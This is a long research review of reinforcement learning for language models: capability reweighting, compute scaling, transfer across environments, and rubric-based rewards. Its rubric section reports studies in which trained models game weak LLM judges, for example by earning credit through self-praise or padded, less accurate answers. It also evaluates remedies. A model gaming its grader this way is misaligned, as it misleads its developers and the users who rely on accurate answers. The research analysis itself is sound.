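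Each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it, so changing 4% of the tokens can redirect the whole solution. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The RL model's answers usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 percentage points.

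Those later choices were hard to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at the same positions, after the same opening, the score was only 14.7%. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain passages cut its score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three-quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording.

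These results count against a simple version of the reweighting view, in which RL just raises the probability of responses that were already probable. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with power sampling, a method that favours the base model's most probable responses. It recovered about 18% of the gain on the easier MATH-500 benchmark and brought no consistent gain on AIME. RL seems to have taught the model which of its less probable choices work. That is still reweighting, but it required information from the grader that the base model's probabilities did not provide.

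The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. Some of the narrowing is therefore avoidable. However, the lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the method has to run both models at once. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created solutions the base model could not have written.

Studies of models' internals also mostly favour reweighting. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes which outputs a model produces, but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that a model's internal features stay largely the same, so it improves mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can widen the range of problems it can solve, but often makes it forget easy ones. Forgetting hides less of the gain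 on unfamiliar tasks, which may explain the large improvement on BoxNet.

Researchers can also test what the grader contributes by making its rewards random or wrong. If a model still improved, it could not have learned from the grader which solutions were correct, so training must have brought out something the model already had, perhaps a useful opening word. Zhang and colleagues list *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues on this question, among works suggesting that RL mainly brings out solutions the base model could already find. But even a large gain from random rewards would show only what that particular model already had, not the limit of what it could learn from correct rewards.

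### Problems the model never solves

When a model never solves a problem, a curriculum can first raise the success rate slightly above zero. If the rate rises from 0.01% to 5%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success rises from 0.08% to 34%. Ordinary RL can then raise the success rate further.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds. In each round, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, up to 256. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the model's limit, and the model learned to imitate them through SFT. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Before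 training, the five models together had 538 failures, counting each problem once for every model that could not solve it in 256 attempts. Training turned 226 of these into successes, while 38 successes became failures.

This is good evidence that the whole procedure expands what a model can do, but it doesn't show that RL alone does so, because the teacher's solutions contain information the model lacked. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base solved 68% of AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, also in 256 attempts. A better test might have shown that the model could already solve some of the problems counted as unsolved.

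*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a teacher. On 90 AIME problems, a small Qwen model's pass@256 was 57.8% before training, 60.0% after plain GRPO and 70.0% after a curriculum with teacher guidance. A developer without a stronger teacher can instead improve the search during training. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) have the model branch off from partly written solutions and adapt the search to each problem's difficulty. They report that this raises pass@k more than ordinary sampling does.

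### When better steps become a new ability

RL may also help a model solve previously unsolved problems by making it better at the steps they require. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time.

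One study tested this using artificial algebraic systems that would not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. It trained models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse, because RL maximises the average reward and can improve performance on one kind of problem while worsening it on another.

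Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they treat a model as incapable of solving a problem if it fails 128 times in a row. A model with a 0.24% success rate would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. The same training would therefore usually count as adding an ability if the cutoff were 128 attempts, but as improving an existing one if it were 1,024.

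The right sampling budget depends on how the model will be used. A user who can't check the answers gets little from one correct solution among 1,024. A developer with a reliable grader can find that solution and train on it, so a model that no longer produces such rare correct solutions may be a worse starting point for further RL.

The distinction between adding abilities and bringing out existing ones matters much less in practice for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. These figures exaggerate the effect, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. But if RL makes each step more reliable, it can enable a model to usually complete a task for which the base model was too unreliable, even if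 it teaches the model no new steps.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on the leading closed models because they would need access to the base models.

The training runs were also short. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, which produced about 1.6 million rollouts of at most 16,384 tokens each, or less than 27 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training generated trillions of tokens. If Liu and colleagues are right that RL widens a model's range only after prolonged training, most academic experiments would stop too early for the effect to appear.

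Larger models might instead benefit less. *LUMOS* (2026) finds that RL's advantage over SFT narrows substantially at 32 billion parameters, and suggests that RL builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly makes larger ones sample more efficiently. This is plausible, since a stronger base model has more abilities for RL to bring out. But comparing RL with SFT can't show whether either lets a model solve problems its base model could not.

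Nearly all of this evidence also comes from problems that a model answers in a single response, using only what it already knows. In an RL environment, a model can respond to feedback as it works, so it may find a solution that it would be very unlikely to write unaided. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction might help RL get past the limits they found.

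## Do the gains keep growing, and do they carry over to other tasks?

Developers who already use RL need to know how much more it can improve their models. That depends partly on whether the gains continue as they use more compute. It also depends on whether training a model on one set of tasks improves its performance on others, since nobody can build an environment for everything users want done.

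### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how RL gains grow with compute. In most of their experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set several times. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

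R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, R(C) is the resulting pass rate and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. Cmid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose R₀ is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1. The pass rate is then 0.40 at Cmid, 0.56 at ten times Cmid and 0.60 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points, and the next adds about three. If B were 2, the pass rate would already be 0.60 at ten times Cmid.

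Some researchers instead use a log-linear law, R(C) = a + b log₁₀ C, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, with no ceiling. The two laws give similar predictions near the middle of the S-curve but soon diverge. A line tangent to the example curve at its midpoint would predict 0.63 at ten times Cmid and 0.86 at a hundred times Cmid. A developer who relied on the wrong law could badly misjudge the results of a large run.

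Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. But doubling the compute is a weak test. If the run in the example had already reached ten times Cmid, another doubling would add 0.017 on the S-curve and 0.023 on a straight line with the same slope. The fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02 when they repeated the same training three times, so a doubling that late in a run could hardly distinguish between the two laws. A fitted curve also predicted the results of a nearly threefold extrapolation on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout.

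### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling applies only to a particular model, dataset and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe close to GRPO and changed one thing at a time. The largest reported gain came from using more precise numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This helped because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these errors distort the updates.

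Switching the loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's weights, from DAPO to CISPO also raised the ceiling. Under DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has shifted too far, while CISPO limits the token's influence but still lets the model learn from it. Larger batches and longer outputs helped too, although both slowed progress at first, so a developer who ran only short trials would have rejected some of the best choices. Model size also mattered, as the larger Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute.

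Other choices mainly affected the speed of training. When the model generated new rollouts while training continued, it reached about the same ceiling sooner, because fewer chips sat idle. The method of scaling the advantages made little difference, as did the number of rollouts per problem when the total number of rollouts stayed the same.

When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time, most versions now reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. If Cmid stayed the same, reaching 90% of the possible gain would take about 16% more compute. Several of the choices probably protect against the same instabilities, so a recipe that includes most of them can do without one. This makes it hard to sort training choices permanently into those that raise the ceiling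 and those that save time.

### How much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information. For a pass rate p, the average number of bits per rollout is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a 2% pass rate, about the lowest that developers find useful, this is about 0.14 bits.

The model may have to write a long response to get that fraction of a bit. In most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a rollout could contain about 14,000 tokens of output. In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. If it gave the correct next token a 25% probability, seeing that token would provide two bits. At that rate, 14,000 tokens of text would provide 28,000 bits, or 200,000 times as much as a rollout at a 2% pass rate.

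The comparison exaggerates RL's disadvantage, because many of the bits in ordinary text only reflect details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose. A reward measures something the developer cares about, which is whether the attempt worked. Selecting the best of a thousand strategies that a model already has takes only about ten bits, but learning a thousand unfamiliar facts from pass-or-fail rewards would take far more.

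This may explain how RL improves models so much with so little information. The 1.6 million rollouts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment provided at most one bit each, or 200 kilobytes in total, yet training on them roughly doubled Qwen's single-attempt score on AIME. It also suggests that RL will be least efficient where the model has no suitable strategy to select.

### The case that RL scales poorly

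Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that RL is a poor way to turn more compute into more capable models. He points partly to RL's low information rate, which falls further as tasks get longer because the model has to write more for each reward. He also points to the log-linear pattern, in which each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. Developers could accept this at first because RL was a tiny part of their budgets.

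According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. A tenfold increase in RL compute would have raised total training compute by only about a third, but another tenfold increase would have more than tripled it. Developers have already used much of the growth that was possible while RL was a small share of total compute. RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

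Benchmark scores may understate the value of the later gains. When a task has hundreds of steps, a small gain in the reliability of each step can take a model from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The length of task a model can complete could therefore grow much faster than its score on a short test, even if that score grows only logarithmically. A levelling-off may also reflect the developer's current training problems more than any limit of RL.

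A result from *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) supports the second reply. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours of the same training raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 percentage points. Training it instead in 400 new environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised the average by 3.37 points, more than 20 times as much per GPU-hour. Another team ran the continued training, so the environments may not have been the only difference.

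This counts against treating any one plateau as final, but it doesn't answer Ord's main point. Gains from new environments may also level off, and the cost of those environments has to be counted. The model was also much smaller than frontier models. A direct test would require training a frontier model over several tenfold increases in RL compute while adding new environments.

### More kinds of practice

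Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the variety of environments itself accounts for the gains. Each environment is a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it. In one environment, the program differentiates a function and asks the model to recover the original, so the program never has to solve an integral.

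Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level once the model solves at least 90% of the problems at the current hardest level. This avoids wasting groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail. With a fixed range of easy problems, training on sorting eventually stopped because the model had mastered all of them. Too many problems were beyond the model when the fixed range was very wide.

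To test whether gains carry over to other tasks, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every increase in the number of training environments improved the results. Since a single environment could generate unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from having more kinds of problems.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to tool-using agents. They collected thousands of themes from descriptions of real software services, tool documentation and product plans. For each theme, an agent searched the web and built a database, and a coding agent then wrote tools for reading and changing it. They kept a tool only if it ran and passed more than half of its tests. This left 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools in total.

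They generated tasks in two ways. In one, a program picks a plausible sequence of tools and runs it, and a language model then writes a request that the sequence would satisfy. In the other, a language model writes a difficult request, a program that solves it and another program that checks answers. They kept a task only if an agent solved it in at least two of five attempts. This filter removes many broken tasks, but it also removes any that are too hard for the agent.

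Dong and colleagues then measured performance in four test domains: database work, web search, conversations that need several tool calls, and airline customer service. The average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. It jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then rose more slowly.

That increase overstates what RL in the environments achieved. The score at zero environments matches that of the original Qwen3-8B model, but the trained version had also learned to imitate 40,000 task attempts by a version of ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 before RL began. Some of the gain therefore probably came from distillation. The gain was also uneven. The web search score rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the increase in the average. The score for non-live function calls, another part of the same tool-use benchmark, fell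 from 90.2% to 83.3%.

### When practice in one place does harm elsewhere

Studies that train a model in only one environment find much less carry-over. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text-based environments, one at a time: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in a game, household chores and moving around a grid. The 3-billion-parameter model improved by 78.6 points at household chores after training on them. But the two models gained an average of only 3.3 and 3.4 points in unfamiliar environments, less than a tenth of their average gains in the environments where they had trained.

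The averages combine large gains and large losses. Practising with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1. The model had learned to search for a few important details instead of pasting in the whole request, which also works for shopping. Practising on the grid lowered the same model's shopping score to 10.3. The grid environment lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model had come to depend on the list.

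Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found losses in most unfamiliar environments. When they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on household chores, its success rate on chores rose by 47 points, but its success rate on shopping fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. However, the model had been almost unable to shop until they gave it 20 steps of RL in the shopping environment just before the experiment. The fall may therefore be better evidence of how easily a model loses a new skill than of whether chores can teach shopping. A version that had first imitated examples from several of the environments fell much less, from 38.3% to 30.5%, but this preparation made its performance less stable in an environment that the examples had left out.

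Training did less damage to performance on other tasks when the environment gave the model more text to read and required longer plans. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was better preparation for a simulated science laboratory than the more realistic household environment. With only four environments, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, so Liu and colleagues tested one part of it directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model saw. After training in Sokoban, the first model's shopping success was 24.8% with the added details and 15.0% without them. Both figures are below the 34.4% it started with, so the details reduced the harm but did not turn it into a gain.

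### Why the results differ

The number of environments is the most obvious difference. In a single environment, a model can earn full reward through a habit that works nowhere else, such as relying on a list of valid actions. If it trains in hundreds of environments, that habit will lower its reward in most of them. Zeng and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. Under otherwise identical conditions, training in one environment gave the worst results and training in 256 gave the best.

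It also matters how unfamiliar the test is. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new tasks, which change the goal or the starting conditions, from new environments, which change the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it gets. By this definition, *RLVE*'s 400 environments are closer to 400 families of tasks, because the model always reads a problem and writes an answer. Its results are good evidence that reasoning carries over to new problems, but weaker evidence that a model can adapt to new software. The single-environment studies were a harder test because they changed the commands and feedback as well as the goals.

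Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks the same and varied only the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They made three versions of each of five components: the instructions, the tools' names and formats, the presentation of results, the handling of past messages and the working procedure. From the 243 (3⁵) possible harnesses, they chose 18 for training so that every pair of component versions appeared equally often.

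A model with 30 billion parameters that had trained in only one harness scored 59.8% there but 48.1% in unfamiliar ones. After training in all 18, it scored 59.6% in the original harness and 58.6% in unfamiliar ones. Much of a model's apparent skill at a task can therefore depend on the format in which it practised, and developers can remove most of that dependence with almost no drop in the original score.

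However, the unfamiliar harnesses were new combinations of parts the model had already seen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was a harder test because it came from outside the set, and the improvement there was smaller, from 46.0% to 49.6%. More variety didn't always help. With a smaller model and the same amount of training, the 18 chosen harnesses gave better results than all 243, even though the larger set included the harnesses used in the test. The model may have had too little practice with each of the 243, because the 300 training steps provided only about 20 task slots per harness, compared with about 267 for the set of 18.

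The studies suggest that broad training is worthwhile, but they don't yet show how far its benefits extend. *Agent-World* comes closest to the work developers want from agents, but it combines RL with imitation of another model. A cleaner comparison would give every version the same imitation training and vary only the number of RL environments.

### From short tasks to long ones

Training a model on long tasks is expensive, so developers would like training on short ones to carry over. Simple arithmetic suggests that it can. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task. It will complete a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 200-step task almost never. If RL raises its success on the 20-step task to 90%, it must now get about 99.5% of steps right. It would then complete the 200-step task 35% of the time without having practised it.

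On the same assumptions, short tasks would still use compute more efficiently even for a very reliable model. A model that completes the short task 98% of the time would complete the long one 82% of the time. About 85% of groups of eight short rollouts would contain only successes and so give GRPO no training signal, compared with about 20% of groups of long rollouts. But a long rollout takes ten times as much compute, so short tasks would still provide nearly twice as many useful groups for the same compute.

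The argument for training on long tasks therefore depends on their requiring skills that short tasks don't. An agent that works for hours must remember what it has already changed and notice when an early mistake is spoiling later work. Xi and colleagues found that this sort of skill carries over poorly. Lost or inconsistent memory of earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures in the shop among models trained there, but 21.9% among models trained elsewhere.

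Xi and colleagues also tested whether training on easy tasks helps with hard ones in the same environment. In the shop, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5. In the search environment, the score rose only from 10.4 to 21.1. In the crafting game, the model scored 47.4 on hard tasks after training on easy tasks alone, 57.3 after hard tasks alone, and 64.0 after easy tasks followed by hard ones. Training on easy tasks helped there, but it didn't replace training on hard ones. However, the tasks were sorted by how often a model failed them, so a short task can count as hard.

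Other evidence is less direct. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing outputs of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the model's performance ceiling. Practice at length may teach something extra, or the model may just have had more room to reason. Dong and colleagues report that their model improved most on long search and coding tasks outside its training. However, its practice tasks averaged more than 20 turns, and the team didn't train a version on shorter tasks for comparison. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could use the same amount of compute to train one model on short versions of a set of tasks and another on long versions, then test both on tasks longer than either had practised.

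## Can rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work without a single right answer?

Most of the RL described so far depends on a program to tell right answers from wrong ones. No program can do that for medical advice or an explanation of a research field, where many answers may be good. A rubric breaks the judgement into weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a language model called the judge decides which of them a response meets.

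### From a list of criteria to a reward

The reward is the weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight:

R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Some criteria have negative weights because they describe faults. In a common version of the formula, a response that avoids the fault gains the absolute value of that weight.

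Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the example of a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose one response calculates 780 mEq and advises giving all of it. Another recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation and ignores the patient's test results. On five of the rubric's seven criteria, they would score as follows:

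| Criterion | Weight | Full-dose response | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 8/18 = 0.44 | 10/18 = 0.56 |

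The cautious response scores higher, but a response that recommends five times the safe dose still gets nearly half marks. The result depends heavily on the weights. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numerical weights with a fixed value for each category of criterion, including 0.9 for avoiding a fault, which would change the two rewards to 0.40 and 0.60. Even then, GRPO would make the full-dose response more likely if it scored above its group's average.

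### How rubrics differ from other graders

An answer key is equivalent to a rubric whose only criterion is whether the final answer is correct. Rubrics can also supplement answer keys, for instance by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which mixing checkable problems with rubric-graded questions worked better than using either alone.

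The older method for open-ended tasks is to show people pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict which one they prefer. This requires many comparisons, and the reward model often learns to favour superficial features such as length. It also gives a score without a reason, whereas with a rubric a developer can see which criteria a response met.

A simpler option is to ask a judge for an overall mark from 1 to 10, but this gives the judge no criteria for a good answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers, one approved by medical practitioners and the other a deliberately altered version of it. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and the smallest judges benefited most. Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version combined the two methods by having the judge read the whole rubric and then give a single mark, with no weighted sum.

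### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 rollouts per question. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat training on a single overall score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA gain is smaller but more reassuring, because the test is multiple-choice and a model can't raise its score by writing in a style that a judge favors.

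HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, so it can supply training rewards as well as test scores. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL with an overall mark | 23.9% |
| RL with an overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
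| RL with model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL with model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference answer or a rubric. Compared with training on an overall mark alone, adding a reference answer gained 7.8 points, adding a rubric written without a reference answer gained 8.1, and using both gained 12. Human-written rubrics did no better than those a model derived from a reference answer, which suggests that experts could sometimes write one good answer instead of a rubric. But HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them.

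### When the judge misapplies the rubric

If a judge mistakenly rewards a behavior, RL makes that behavior more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. Ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

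In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in judges with no added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. They ran each experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and again with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and much more expensive judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

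Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share also rose for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini.

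These figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean that most of the model's marks were undeserved. They could also rise without any reward hacking, because as real improvements become rarer, the judge's random errors make up a larger share of what it newly credits.

Scores for whole responses are therefore better evidence. The panel's scores for the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, although GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 31.6% on HealthBench. So training with the weak judge helped at first, but more than half of it was wasted or harmful.

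The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it only implied the required point, or when it said something related but less precise. For instance, a judge might credit a response with explaining why a partial dose is safer when the response had only recommended one. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but only about a seventh as many.

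### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse response if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

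The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubrics. Training made the responses almost three times as long. It raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6 but lowered factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, relevance from 5.9 to 4.8 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8.

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, and only 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not every false statement a model might make. A longer response has more chances to include the listed facts, and the rubric often doesn't penalize its extra errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer responses did meet more of the criteria about what to include, but they present this as a correlation, not proof of the cause.

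The reversal also depends partly on the judges' instructions. Judges working without a rubric had to rate conciseness separately and mark a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Other judges might have cared more about completeness. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, since few people would want a medical answer with more errors.

The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where about 23% of the rubric weight concerns things to avoid. Excluding ties, judges using its rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of conversations, while judges without them preferred the original on 57%. The trained model was the same one as before, so the result doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would have prevented the problem.

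### Do the remedies work?

Using a better judge greatly reduced the number of undeserved credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. It also cut the fall in overall quality, as rated without rubrics, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a better judge still can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and even in science the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

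Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to change the criteria from step to step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all the rollouts in a group. This makes it harder for a model to gain from a trick that satisfies only one criterion. For example, if a response leads its group by five points and half the criteria are dropped at random, a lead that comes from a single criterion will be either five or zero at any given step, while a lead that comes from five criteria worth one point each will usually be two or three.

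Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check the trained model's progress on other benchmarks. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the hard part of HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions. Dropping similar criteria together helped further, because no near-duplicate remained to reward the same trick. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses made the final HealthBench results worse than leaving the criteria unchanged.

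However, dropping criteria only slowed the decline. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points under ordinary training. Ordinary training also peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench and 67.5% on ResearchQA, higher than the late averages with half the criteria dropped. A developer who can run occasional checks with a strong judge would therefore do better to stop training at the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues estimate the peak without a judge by measuring how closely the model's usual behaviour matches its behaviour when it can see the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this match was closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

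### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric most needs to be accurate about the best responses. They start from a standard result about RL with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal trained model gives response y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the response's original probability, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 0.9 about 3,000 times as much as that of a response with a reward of 0.1. The highest-scoring responses soon dominate, so it matters a great deal if some of them don't deserve their scores.

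Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then compare the two highest-scoring responses from a set written by stronger models and add criteria to tell them apart. In one medical case, it added a requirement that the response say urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. They repeated this several times and trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics. Training with the refined rubrics instead of the initial ones raised its win rate on medical questions against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, from 21.7% to 34.4%. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Refining the rubrics with one pair of weaker responses hardly helped.

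Some of this gain is probably distillation, because the new criteria came from stronger models' responses. But imitating two such responses per question through SFT gave a win rate of only 25.8%, so using them to write rubrics seems to have worked better. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, which may have inflated the results, though HealthBench's human-written criteria provide a partial check. The rubrics also remained poor at their intended task, picking the better of two strong responses 47.9% of the time, up from 40.3%, counting ties as failures. Longer training still eventually made the model worse, although the decline began later.

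### Training without a judge

A model can often meet a rubric much better if it reads the rubric before answering. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues' model earned 0.75 from the panel this way before training, about twice its best score after training with GPT-4o-mini. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to answer as if it had seen the rubric. The model writes a response from the question alone. A frozen copy of the original model, which also sees the rubric, calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in that response. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model gets feedback on every token without a judge scoring the response.

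Across four Qwen models, the new method raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, while GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. These differences are too small to favour either method on quality, but GRPO needed 80 judge calls for each training question. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO did better on science, at 39.2% compared with 35.9%. On the main test sets, the new method captured only about a fifth of the benefit of seeing the rubric in medicine and about a ninth in science.

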